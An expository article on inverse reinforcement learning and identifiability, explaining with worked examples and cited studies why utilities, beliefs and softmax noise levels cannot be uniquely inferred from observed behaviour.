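# Identifying beliefs and utilities from behaviour when several explanations fit

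## How utilities and beliefs are inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent (a person, an animal or a machine) wants from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a number that scores what happens, and computes the behaviour that collects the most of it. IRL instead starts from recorded behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000) suggested in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that machines could use IRL to learn skills from demonstrations, and that scientists could use it to find out what a natural system is optimising.

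Economists were already working on much the same problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and gives an example of why a utility function is useful even when there is a good record of behaviour. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data show almost nothing about how drivers would respond to a lower one. Economists therefore used Danish car owners' choices under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other taxes. The accuracy of these predictions depends on how well the preferences were estimated.

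Some AI safety researchers, most prominently Stuart Russell, have proposed IRL as a way for AI systems to learn human values. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans say they think the approach is promising but point out a difficulty, which is that nobody can observe a person's preferences or beliefs directly, so both must be inferred from the same behaviour.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

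A sequential decision problem consists of states (the situations the agent can be in) and actions (what it can do there). When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives a reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). The agent is modelled as pursuing these rewards, so the reward function r is the sequential form of a utility function.

Later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35 of its face value. Putting these pieces together gives the value of an action:

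Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the value of continuing from the next state s′, and the sum is over all possible next states. A rational agent takes the action with the highest Q.

The probabilities in that formula are the ones the agent believes and plans with, which may differ from the true ones. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes she knew it was closed will have to conclude that she wanted a walk.

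A policy π(a|s) is the probability that an agent takes action a in state s. Observing the agent in one environment, even forever, can reveal at most its policy.

An optimal agent does the same thing every time it is in the same state, unless two actions tie. People don't, so most work on IRL uses a softer rule. Under softmax choice the agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/σ), where σ is the temperature, or noise level. Near zero the agent almost always takes the best action; at high temperatures it chooses almost at random. (Many papers write the rule with 1/σ, under the letter α or β, so that a large number means little noise.)

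*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and colleagues, illustrates the softmax rule with Tom, who is choosing between an Italian and a French restaurant. A bad meal is worth −10 to him, a good one 6 and a spectacular one 8. The Italian restaurant produces these with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the French one with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, so the expected utilities are 3.2 for Italian and 5.3 for French. If Tom maximises expected utility, he always chooses the French restaurant. If he follows the softmax rule, he chooses it 89% of the time with σ = 1 but only 55% of the time with σ = 10, although his utilities are the same in both cases.

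Economists derive the same formula from different assumptions. In their model, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person always picks the best option, but the observer can't see some of what makes it best at the time, so the choices look random to the observer.

### Inference as inversion

All of this runs forwards, from wants to actions. An agent model is a rule that takes a utility function, a set of beliefs and a noise level and returns a policy. Inference runs the rule backwards, and the usual tool is Bayes' theorem:

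P(r | behaviour) ∝ P(r) × π_r(a₁|s₁) × π_r(a₂|s₂) × …

P(r) is the probability the observer assigns to the reward function r before seeing any actions. Each further factor is the probability that an agent with reward r would take the action the observer saw. The observer then raises the probability of reward functions that make the observed actions likely and lowers that of the others. If the agent's beliefs are also unknown, the observer adds them to the formula and infers them jointly with r.

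In *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe proposed that people make sense of one another in this way, which they called "inverse planning". Their first example is a woman who is walking down a street, turns round and runs the other way. Perhaps she noticed that she was going in the wrong direction, remembered something important she had left behind, or saw someone she would rather not meet. The first two explanations concern what she knows, and the third concerns whom she dislikes. The three researchers write that there are "typically many configurations of beliefs and desires consistent with any sequence of behavior".

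### One choice with three explanations

A small example makes the trouble exact. A person chooses each evening between a restaurant and a café. The restaurant may be closed. It is worth u to her if open and 0 if closed, and she believes that it is open with probability q. The café is surely open and worth 1. The expected utility of setting out for the restaurant is therefore qu, against 1 for the café, and softmax choice gives

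P(restaurant) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(qu − 1)/σ))

Over a long run of evenings she sets out for the restaurant 80% of the time. The formula yields 0.8 exactly when (qu − 1)/σ equals ln(0.8/0.2), which is ln 4, or 1.386. How much does she like the restaurant? At least these three answers fit:

| Temperature σ | Believed chance that it is open, q | Utility if open, u | P(restaurant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.98 | 80% |
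| 1 | 0.4 | 5.97 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.12 | 80% |

The first person likes the restaurant about three times as much as the café and is fairly sure it will be open. The second likes it six times as much but doubts it will be open, so she chooses it no more often than the first. The third has the same beliefs as the first and a weaker preference, but follows that preference more reliably. All three choose the restaurant on 80% of evenings, so counting how often they go there can't distinguish them.

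Other combinations fit as well as these three. Solving for u gives u = (1 + 1.386σ)/q, so for every positive temperature σ and non-zero belief q, there is a utility u that fits the behaviour. This utility can take any value above 1.

That lower end means that she prefers an open restaurant to the café, whatever her beliefs and noise level. If she had mostly gone to the café, we couldn't even tell which of the two she preferred, because a low enough q can keep someone away from a restaurant she likes better.

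The three utilities also represent preferences of different strengths. The example fixes the zero and the unit of the scale by setting the closed restaurant at 0 and the café at 1, so they cannot be the same preference in different units.

### Identifiability, and why more data may not help

In statistics, two explanations are observationally equivalent if they give every possible observation the same probability, as the three rows do. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would fix it uniquely, and partially identifiable if such data would only narrow it down to a set. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, give the usual textbook definition, which is roughly that a parameter is identifiable when no two of its values lead to the same distribution of data (the mapping from parameters to distributions is injective). Lewbel (2018), in *The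 Identification Zoo*, found more than two dozen terms for kinds of identification in economics alone, but the three terms defined here are enough for behaviour.

Dufour and Hsiao (2006) also define identifiability for functions of the parameters. A function is identifiable if all observationally equivalent structures give it the same value. In the restaurant example, u, q and σ are not individually identifiable, but (qu − 1)/σ is, because it equals 1.386 in every explanation that fits. So we can answer some questions about a model's parameters even when none of them is individually identifiable, and whether that is enough depends on what we want to know.

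More data reduces sampling error but does not resolve non-identifiability. Suppose the observer has seen 100 evenings, 80 of them at the restaurant. The 95% confidence interval for (qu − 1)/σ is then about 0.9 to 1.9. After 10,000 evenings with the same proportions, it narrows to about 1.34 to 1.44. But the uncertainty about u has hardly shrunk, because the second fit in the table is still as good as the first.

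Bayes' theorem doesn't solve this problem. Observationally equivalent explanations give the data the same probability, so the odds between them stay the same however many observations are made. A program that runs Bayesian inference on the restaurant data will still print an average value for u, and perhaps a plausible-looking interval, but within the set of explanations that fit, those numbers come from the prior.

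An experiment by Baker and colleagues contains both kinds of uncertainty. Sixteen adults watched an animated mouse run to a piece of cheese from four starting points in a box with one internal wall. In one condition the mouse ran roughly straight to the cheese. In the other it went first to a particular spot in the middle, then to the cheese. The first run was the same in both conditions. After each run the adults judged which path the mouse would take from a new starting point. In the detour condition, their confidence in a detour grew with every run, because each run gave them data they had lacked.

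In the straight-line condition, though, all four paths also crossed the spot in the middle, so "get to the cheese by way of the spot" fitted what the adults saw just as well as "get to the cheese". The adults consistently favoured the direct route, but the experimenters had told them beforehand that the mouse had learned to run more or less directly. Baker and colleagues' model gives the same result because its prior favours simple goals. A run from a place where the two goals require different paths would have helped to distinguish them much more than further runs from the same four places.

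### What remains ambiguous for an optimal, well-informed agent

The ambiguity is present without the realistic additions of uncertain belief and noise. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward function is not identifiable even from perfect information about optimal behaviour, and that Russell had already noticed this in 1998.

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards are compatible with an optimal policy. Let the reward depend on the state alone, and write it as a list R with one number per state. Let P_π be the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, and P_a the table when it takes action a everywhere. The policy is optimal for R if and only if, for every action a,

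(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R equals R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + …, which gives the value of each state as the discounted sum of the rewards the agent will collect, on average, from that state onward. The inequality then requires the agent's own action to lead, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as any other action would. Since the inequality is linear in R, the rewards that satisfy it usually form a whole region, which Ng and Russell call degeneracy.

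Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort the contents of that region by cause.

**Constant rewards.** If every state pays the same, every policy is optimal, including the one on record. Algebraically, R = 0 turns each inequality into 0 ≥ 0. An agent that doesn't care what happens may do anything at all, so no experiment on an optimal agent can exclude indifference. Amin and Singh deal with this by decree: their definition of success lets an algorithm return any answer when the true reward is constant, and demands the right answer otherwise. That seems reasonable, as the hypothesis of total indifference predicts nothing. (It survives only because an optimal agent may break ties however it likes. Under softmax choice an indifferent diner would split her evenings equally, and the 80% would rule her out.)

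**Shifts and rescaling.** Adding the same number c to the reward of every state raises the value of every policy by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, each policy gains 10. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number only changes the units. Amin and Singh give the example of a world of four states with rewards (1, 2, 3, 4). Subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 turns these into (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), and an optimal agent behaves identically under both lists in every environment built from those four states. This ambiguity is harmless, and an analyst can remove it by convention, for instance by setting the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1. The convention assumes that the process never ends, because an agent that could end it would choose differently if each further step gave a reward of +1 rather than −1. It also assumes optimal choice, because under softmax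 at a fixed temperature, scaling rewards up makes behaviour more consistent.

**Different rewards with the same best policy.** This is the harmful kind of ambiguity. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a walled grid that, wherever it starts, takes a shortest path to a square x and stays there. Its policy is the same whether it cares only about x or also likes another square, y, though less than x, and picks the shortest paths to x that pass through y.

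One can calculate the range of utilities that fit an agent's behaviour. For example, an agent in a corridor of seven cells can step left, step right or stay. It receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in cell 7, an unknown reward v for each step in cell 3, and nothing in the other cells. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent always walks to cell 7 and stays there.

- If v were above 0.729 (which is 0.9³), an agent in cell 3 would do better to stay where it is than to walk the four steps to cell 7.
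- If v were below −6.561, an agent in cell 2 would rather stay put for ever than cross cell 3 on its way.
- For any value in between, walking to cell 7 is the unique best policy from every cell.

The observer cannot tell whether this agent likes or hates cell 3, even after seeing everything the agent will ever do in this corridor.

This ambiguity is harmless if a robot only has to copy the agent in the same corridor, because every value of v in the range produces the right behaviour. Amin and Singh accept this kind of imitation as a reasonable objective. But the ambiguity matters when the environment changes. If a wall is placed between cells 3 and 7, an agent with v = 0.5 that starts on the near side will settle in cell 3, while an agent with v = −5 will avoid it.

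Ng and Russell proposed choosing, from the candidate rewards, the one under which the recorded policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule always produces an answer, but the behaviour supports that answer no better than it supports the rejected candidates. Amin and Singh tested a rule of this type on simulated mazes of 100 squares, in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. For each of 100 random mazes, they gave the method the agent's complete optimal policy in that maze alone and tried ten settings. Even with the best combination of maze and setting, the estimated reward of at least one square was off by more than 5, an error too large to distinguish the squares with a reward of 1 from the empty ones.

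### Counting the unknowns

Amin and Singh assume that both the agent and the observer know the environment. If the observer must also infer the agent's beliefs, the unknowns outnumber the constraints that the agent's behaviour provides. Rawat and Rust ask whether a policy determines the discount factor, rewards and believed transitions that together produce it.

A small world with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 state-action pairs, each with an unknown reward. For each pair, the agent also has beliefs about which of the 10 states comes next. Those ten probabilities must add up to one, so only nine are free, which gives 40 × 9 = 360 unknown belief probabilities. The discount factor brings the total to 401 unknowns, not counting the temperature.

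On the other side stands the policy. In each of the 10 states it assigns probabilities to 4 actions, and these too must add up to one, which leaves 3 free numbers per state and 30 altogether. The observer has 30 equations for 401 unknowns. (Rawat and Rust's own formula gives 431 for a world of this size, since it counts three rewards per state instead of four, and all ten probabilities in each belief instead of nine. The conclusion is the same.)

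A strictly optimal agent provides even less information. Ties aside, it takes one action in each state, so it has only 4¹⁰ (about a million) possible policies. Each policy is compatible with a continuum of possible rewards and beliefs.

In the small world, nine tenths of the unknowns are beliefs, and their number grows with the square of the number of states. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 rewards and 39,600 belief probabilities, but only 300 numbers in the policy. Much applied work therefore assumes that people believe the true transition probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. If the analyst can measure those probabilities, this assumption removes all 360 belief unknowns from the small world. If the analyst also takes the discount factor as known, 40 unknown rewards and 30 equations remain. The shortfall of ten equations, one for each state, corresponds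 to reward shaping, a change to the rewards that leaves the policy unchanged.

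## What softmax noise reveals and what it hides

The ten missing equations belong to a softmax agent. The frequencies of its choices show which action is best and by how much, while an optimal agent's choices show only which action is best.

### Frequencies measure the gaps between values

Take two actions, a and b, in the same state. Dividing one softmax probability by the other cancels everything they share and leaves

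π(a|s) / π(b|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − Q(s,b))/σ)

so that, with natural logarithms,

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = σ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s))

Tom chose the French restaurant 89% of the time with σ = 1. An observer who knows σ can estimate the utility gap between the restaurants as ln(0.89/0.11) = 2.09, close to the true gap of 5.3 − 3.2 = 2.1. If Tom always went to the better restaurant, any positive gap would fit his choices.

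Now suppose a Thai restaurant, worth 1.2 to Tom, opens nearby. An optimal Tom never visits the Thai or the Italian restaurant, so nobody can learn from his dinners which of the two he prefers. A softmax Tom visits both now and then, and he visits the Italian one about 7.4 times as often, which gives a utility gap of 2.

This way of measuring works badly when there is very little noise. For the woman choosing between the restaurant and the café, the gap is u − 1 if the restaurant is certain to be open. With u = 2 and σ = 0.1, she goes to the café about once in 22,000 evenings, or once in 60 years. With u = 3 she would go even less often, but no record would be long enough to show the difference.

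With a lot of noise, each choice is weak evidence. Suppose the observer has seen her go to the restaurant three evenings in a row and wants to know whether u is 2 or 0.5. At σ = 1 she goes to the restaurant with probability 0.7311 if u = 2 and 0.3775 if u = 0.5, so the three visits are (0.7311/0.3775)³ = 7.3 times as likely if u = 2. At σ = 10 the two probabilities are 0.5250 and 0.4875, and the same three visits are only 1.25 times as likely if u = 2. If u is 2, the observer needs about 90 times as many evenings at σ = 10 as at σ = 1 to gather the same evidence on average.

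That is a shortage of data, and more evenings will cure it. They will not cure the ambiguities below.

### From frequencies back to rewards

The gaps in Q are not yet rewards, because Q combines the reward now with the value of everything that follows. To separate them, one needs the value V(s) of being in a state. The usual model of a softmax agent in both economics and IRL defines it as

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

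where the sum is over all actions b. This is a smoothed maximum. It lies above the highest Q by at most σ times the logarithm of the number of actions, and it approaches the highest Q as σ goes to zero.

With this definition the softmax rule becomes π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/σ), and taking logarithms gives σ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Since Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)], where the average is over the states that may follow action a, it follows that

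r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

This inversion formula uses the agent's believed transition probabilities, which we assume for now are the true ones. The observer can estimate π by counting choices and the transition probabilities by counting what follows each choice, but nobody observes V.

Cao and colleagues proved that V can be any function of the state. If we choose a number for each state and compute r from the formula, an agent with that reward will follow the recorded policy and have the chosen V as its value function. This is because, with r from the formula, r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] equals σ log π(a|s) + V(s). Putting this into the definition of V gives back V(s), because the probabilities in each state sum to one. The chosen V is therefore the only solution to the agent's planning problem. In the small world, V consists of ten free numbers, one per state, which account for the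 ten missing equations.

The simplest choice is V = 0 everywhere. The reward is then σ log π(a|s), or log π(a|s) when σ = 1. As Rawat and Rust point out, taking the logarithm of the observed frequencies therefore gives a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly. An agent with this reward has no reason to think ahead, since every state is worth the same to it. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent.

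The same recipe works for any policy that gives every action some probability, so any such behaviour is softmax-optimal for some reward. A perfect fit in one environment is therefore no evidence that people choose by softmax. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) warns that when they don't, the fitted reward still exists but may not be their actual reward.

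### The free part is reward shaping

Here is an example with two states, home and the gym. At each step a woman either stays where she is or moves to the other place. At home she stays 80% of the time, and at the gym she leaves 80% of the time. With σ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the inversion formula gives these rewards for three choices of V (with V = 0 at home in all of them):

| V at the gym | Stay home | Go to the gym | Stay at the gym | Go home |
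|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| 10 | −0.22 | −10.61 | −0.61 | 9.78 |
| −10 | −0.22 | 7.39 | −2.61 | −10.22 |

V = 0, V = 10 and V = −10 all produce the same 80% and 20%. With V = 0, she mildly dislikes the gym. With V = 10, she hates going there and is delighted to leave, and with V = −10, she loves going there and hates leaving.

Changing V from 0 to 10 lowers the reward for going to the gym by 9, raises the reward for each further step there by 1, and raises the reward for leaving by 10. This is like making a deposit on entry, earning interest while she stays and getting the money back when she leaves. At a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted value of these changes is zero however long she stays, so they give her no reason to change her plans.

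This deposit is a case of reward shaping, which adds γE[h(s′)] − h(s) to the reward for any function h of the state. Changing V in the inversion formula has the same effect, with h equal to minus the change. Conversely, if two rewards produce the same policy, subtracting one from the other cancels the σ log π terms and leaves only a shaping term. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with this result, and Cao and colleagues with stating it in the language of IRL. So when the temperature, transitions and discount factor are known, shaping is the only remaining ambiguity in the reward.

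In the corridor of seven cells, every value of v between −6.561 and 0.729 fitted the optimal agent's behaviour, but exactly one value fits if the agent follows the softmax rule and the observer knows that rewards depend only on the cell. Because rewards depend only on the cell, a shaping term would have to be the same whether the agent steps left, steps right or stays, so h must be equal in neighbouring cells and therefore throughout the corridor. A constant h adds the same amount to every reward, and the cells with known rewards rule that out.

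*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that, even without such a restriction, all rewards consistent with the behaviour give the same difference in value between any two policies in the same environment. This is because the deposit adds the same total to every policy that starts from the same state. For example, all three rewards in the table put going to the gym and staying there 13.9 below staying home for ever.

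These rewards no longer predict the same behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose the gym closes, so that setting out for it only brings the woman back home. Staying and setting out now lead to the same place, so only their immediate rewards affect her choice. She sets out 20% of the time with the V = 0 rewards, 0.003% with the V = 10 rewards, and 99.95% with the V = −10 rewards. A record of her behaviour in a second environment can therefore distinguish these rewards, and a later section explains when it does.

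### Strong preferences or little noise

So far the observer has known the temperature σ. If σ is unknown, the observer can't determine the scale of the rewards from the policy. Multiplying every reward and σ by 10 makes every Q ten times as large but leaves every Q/σ, and therefore the policy, unchanged. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes this ambiguity in games, where a highly rational player with little at stake behaves just like a highly irrational player with a lot at stake.

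So, as *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) notes, one can't argue about the right temperature before fixing the scale of the reward. (Boltzmann rationality is another name for softmax choice.) Van der Laan and colleagues follow the common practice of setting the temperature to 1 and measuring rewards in the resulting units. This is harmless for one person whose noise level never changes, because in any environment her choices depend only on Q/σ.

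Setting the temperature to 1 stops being harmless when we compare people. Suppose Ann and Ben choose between meals that differ in taste and price, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of the two. Divided by temperature, Ann's weights are 3 and 1, and Ben's are 0.3 and 0.1. If we set both temperatures to 1, Ben cares a tenth as much as Ann about both taste and price. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which is about fitting AI models to individual users, instead requires each person's weights to add up to 1. Ann and Ben then have identical weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and Ben is ten times as noisy.

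Their choices fit both descriptions equally well. But someone who adds up their utilities to decide where they should eat together will give Ben almost no weight under one convention and equal weight under the other.

A second option of known worth can identify σ, and therefore u, for one person. In the restaurant example, the café is worth 1. Suppose an evening at home is worth 0 and the woman chooses the café over staying home 73% of the time. Then σ is the difference in worth divided by the log-odds of her choice, 1/ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. If she chose the café only 52.5% of the time, σ would be about 10. She chooses the restaurant over the café 80% of the time when she is sure it is open, so u is about 2.4 in the first case and 15 in the second.

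### A temperature for each choice

That calculation assumes that she is equally noisy in both choices, but she need not be. People choose more carefully when they are rested, know the options or have been told that the choice matters, and several models let the noise level vary accordingly. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of travel behaviour, describes route-choice models in which the noise level varies from one road link to the next. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits a reward function to people's comparisons of AI outputs. A comparison that probably reflects a bias then counts as weaker evidence about what the person values.

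But suppose that each pair of options may have its own positive temperature, and that we know nothing else about these temperatures. If someone picks a over b 80% of the time, the gap between their values is 1.386 times the temperature for that pair. The gap is 0.014 if the temperature is 0.01, and 139 if it is 100. We can therefore infer only the sign of the gap, which we could also infer from error-free choices.

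A model with a single temperature, by contrast, can be tested. If she picks a over b 80% of the time and b over c 80% of the time, each choice has odds of 4 to 1. The odds multiply because the utility gaps add, so she should pick a over c with odds of 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. If she does so only 70% of the time, the single-temperature model is wrong. Separate temperatures can fit 70%, or any other figure above one half.

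If someone usually picks a over b, b over c and c over a, no utilities will fit those choices, even with separate positive temperatures, because each option would have to be worth more than itself.

Negative temperatures remove this last restriction. An agent with a negative temperature tends to choose the worse option, and does so more often the worse that option is. If the temperature can be negative for any pair, an 80% preference for a over b fits a utility gap of 139 in favour of b just as well. The observer can then identify only indifference, from an even split. A negative temperature would fit the choices someone reliably misjudges, such as long-shot bets, though it sounds absurd as a description of all their choices.

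It follows that a model with variable temperatures needs outside information about when people choose well. The choices themselves cannot provide it.

### Other shapes of error

Softmax also fixes the shape of the curve that relates the difference in value between two options to how often each is chosen. A popular justification for this shape is an axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same whatever else is available. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* points out that the axiom doesn't force the softmax shape when there are only two options, because there are no other alternatives for it to apply to.

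The assumed shape of the error distribution affects the inferred utility gaps. Under softmax, choosing an option 99% of the time implies a gap 3.3 times as large as choosing it 80% of the time. If the errors are normally distributed, the gap is 2.8 times as large. The difference is modest, and both distributions imply that the same option is better.

If the errors can have any distribution, choice frequencies don't even reveal which option is better. Suppose a is worth 1 more than b, and on each occasion an error is added to the value of b: +1.5 with probability 0.8 and −6 with probability 0.2. The error averages zero, but b comes out ahead whenever it is +1.5, so the agent picks the worse option 80% of the time. *Time will tell* (2018) starts from this dependence on the noise distribution and uses response times as a source of the missing information.

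Quantal response equilibrium is a model of games in which players respond noisily to their expected payoffs, which depend in turn on the other players' noisy responses. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortacsu and Kosenok, 2008) proved that the model can fit any distribution of behaviour in any game in which each player picks a strategy once, even under strong restrictions on the errors. The good fit to subjects' behaviour that had impressed experimenters was therefore not, by itself, evidence for the model.

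The model again rules out some behaviour if we require better options to be chosen more often. *S Equilibrium* (2023) describes a game in which no version of quantal response that meets this requirement can reproduce what people mostly chose. The requirement is plausible, but it is an assumption about people, and it rules out the skewed errors in the example above from the start.

### Whether the agent foresees its own noise

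In problems with several steps, the modeller also has to decide whether the agent takes its own future noise into account when it plans. This choice changes the inferred utilities even if everyone agrees on the softmax rule and on σ.

Suppose a person chooses between two doors. The left door leads to a room worth 1. The right door leads to a hall with two rooms, each also worth 1, and she may enter only one of them. She takes the right door two thirds of the time. If we ignore discounting, how much does she like the right door itself?

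Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, applies softmax noise to ordinary values, which assume the agent will choose perfectly from the next step on. The best room behind each door is worth 1, so if she liked neither door for its own sake, she would take each half the time. Since she takes the right door twice as often as the left, the analyst concludes that going through it is worth an extra σ ln 2, or about 0.693σ.

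The model behind the inversion formula assumes that the agent anticipates the noise. It values the hall at

σ log(exp(1/σ) + exp(1/σ)) = 1 + σ ln 2

and the left room at 1. The hall's advantage of 0.693σ makes her take the right door exactly two thirds of the time, and the analyst concludes that she has no preference between the doors.

| | Noise over ordinary values | Noise anticipated in planning |
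|---|---|---|
| Value behind the left door | 1 | 1 |
| Value behind the right door | 1 | 1 + 0.693σ |
| Inferred liking for the right door | 0.693σ | 0 |
| Prediction if the hall gains a third such room | 67% | 75% |

The two models also treat paths differently. Suppose the person likes neither door better and all three rooms are worth the same to her. With noise over ordinary values, she goes to the room on the left half the time and to each room in the hall a quarter of the time, whereas with anticipated noise she goes to each room a third of the time. Rawat and Rust count the uneven split as a bias of Bayesian IRL. That is fair if equally good paths should be equally likely, but people may well plan without considering how they will waver later, and in that case the uneven split is the correct prediction.

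Anticipated noise adds σ ln 2 to the hall's value however alike the two rooms are. This is awkward, because if the rooms differ only in the colour of the carpet, she seems to gain nothing from having both. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* describes a standard remedy, McFadden's nested logit of 1978, which groups similar options and gives each group its own temperature. The analyst must then decide which options are similar.

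### Mistakes or tastes that nobody else can see

There are at least two quite different reasons why a choice between two equally good rooms should be worth more than one room, and which one applies depends on what the noise is.

One interpretation is that the noise consists of mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) interprets softmax choice this way, as an inability to optimise the true reward. On this view a second room adds no value, because the person will enter one or the other more or less at random and get 1 in either case. Even if she foresaw her mistakes perfectly, she would value the hall at 1, not 1 + 0.693σ.

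The other answer, from economists, is that she makes no mistakes, but each option has an extra value, hidden from the observer, that varies from day to day. One evening, for example, she fancies soup and the café has it. On this view a second room is worth having, because on any given day one of the two will suit her better.

The same formula follows if the extra values are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for the largest value in a sample. The probability that option a has the highest total is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/σ), and the average of the highest total is the smoothed maximum V(s), provided the extra values average zero. Kang proves that this model gives the same policy as one in which the agent makes no mistakes and has no hidden tastes, but receives a bonus for unpredictability, measured by the entropy of its policy, and concludes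 that no one can distinguish the two from any record of states and actions.

Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about entropy for its own sake. They mention that Matějka and McKay (2015) derive the softmax rule another way, with the entropy term representing the effort of finding out which option is better. This sensibly explains the noise in a single choice, but Rawat and Rust note that extending it to a sequence of choices would require a model of how the agent learns along the way.

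The difference between mistakes and hidden tastes matters most to someone who wants to help. In the restaurant example, if σ = 1, the café is worth 1, and the restaurant is certain to be open and worth 2.386, the woman goes to the restaurant on 80% of evenings. Should a friend who books her table every evening always book the restaurant?

| What the noise is | Average value when she chooses | Average value if the friend always books the restaurant |
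|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 2.11 | 2.39 |
| Unseen tastes | 2.61 | 2.39 |

If the noise consists of mistakes, she loses 1.386 in utility each evening she goes to the café, and the friend's bookings raise her average by 0.28. If it consists of unseen tastes, she goes to the café exactly when it is better for her that evening, and the bookings lower her average by 0.22. Under the Gumbel model, her café and restaurant evenings are equally good on average, at 2.61 each. Her behaviour, σ and the utilities of 1 and 2.386 are the same in both cases, but overruling her makes her better off only if the noise consists of mistakes.

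Most people's noise is presumably a mixture of the two. We can't infer the proportions from the 80%, and the friend's bookings do more good than harm only if mistakes make up enough of the noise.

Some of the noise may come from outside her decisions. Tran and colleagues warn that a flexible reward can absorb recording errors and the effects of unavailable options, and that these aren't interchangeable with preferences just because they share the softmax mathematics. Perhaps the woman always wants to go to the restaurant, but it is fully booked one evening in five. Or perhaps she goes there every evening, but one time in five her phone's location record puts her in the café next door. An analyst who fits the softmax rule to either record will conclude that she prefers the restaurant by 1.386σ.

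## How false beliefs trade off against utilities

The inversion formula and most of the examples of noise assumed that the agent's beliefs were true. If the observer must also infer the beliefs, a change in the utilities can nearly always offset a change in the assumed beliefs.

### Only the product shows in behaviour

In the restaurant example, the woman's belief q and her utility u affect her choice only through their product, qu, so halving q from 0.8 to 0.4 while doubling u from 2.98 to 5.97 did not change her behaviour.

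The same thing happens in every choice under uncertainty. Decision theorists describe such a choice with states, which are ways the world may turn out ("the restaurant is open"), and acts, each of which leads to some outcome in every state. Let p(s) be the probability that a person gives to state s, and u_s(x) the utility of outcome x in that state. The expected utility of an act f is then

EU(f) = Σ p(s) u_s(f(s))

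Now replace p with any other probabilities p′ that give every state some chance, and replace the utilities with

u′_s(x) = (p(s)/p′(s)) u_s(x)

p′(s) cancels in each term of the sum, so every act keeps the same expected utility. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, explains that even someone who knew all of a person's preferences between acts couldn't tell whether that person's beliefs were p or p′. Choice frequencies don't help either, because under softmax they depend only on the expected utilities and σ.

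Tsakas gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed but may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. Buying it leaves her $90,000 better off if he stays paralysed and $10,000 worse off if he recovers, so she seems to put the chance that he stays paralysed at 10%.

But extra money may be worth more to her if he recovers and she can spend it with him. Suppose it is worth m times as much in that case, and let ρ be her probability that he stays paralysed. She is indifferent when 90ρ = 10m(1 − ρ), which gives the following beliefs:

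| Value of extra money if he recovers, relative to its value if he doesn't (m) | Her probability that he stays paralysed (ρ) |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 50% |

The row with m = 1/2 would describe a woman who needs the money more if she has to pay for his care. All four women make the same insurance decision.

### Savage's assumption and Aumann's objection

The usual way to choose among these explanations is to set m to 1. The statistician Leonard Savage built this choice into his 1954 theory of subjective probability. He proved that anyone whose preferences between acts meet certain conditions chooses as though maximising expected utility, with one utility function for all states. Given such a utility function, only one set of probabilities fits the person's preferences, so bets seem to reveal beliefs. Under this assumption, someone who would rather win $10 if it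 rains than $10 if it stays dry must think rain more likely.

However, the probabilities are unique only among explanations in which utility doesn't depend on the state. Savage's conditions guarantee that such an explanation exists, but not that it is the true one. The rescaling above produces infinitely many other explanations that fit the same preferences.

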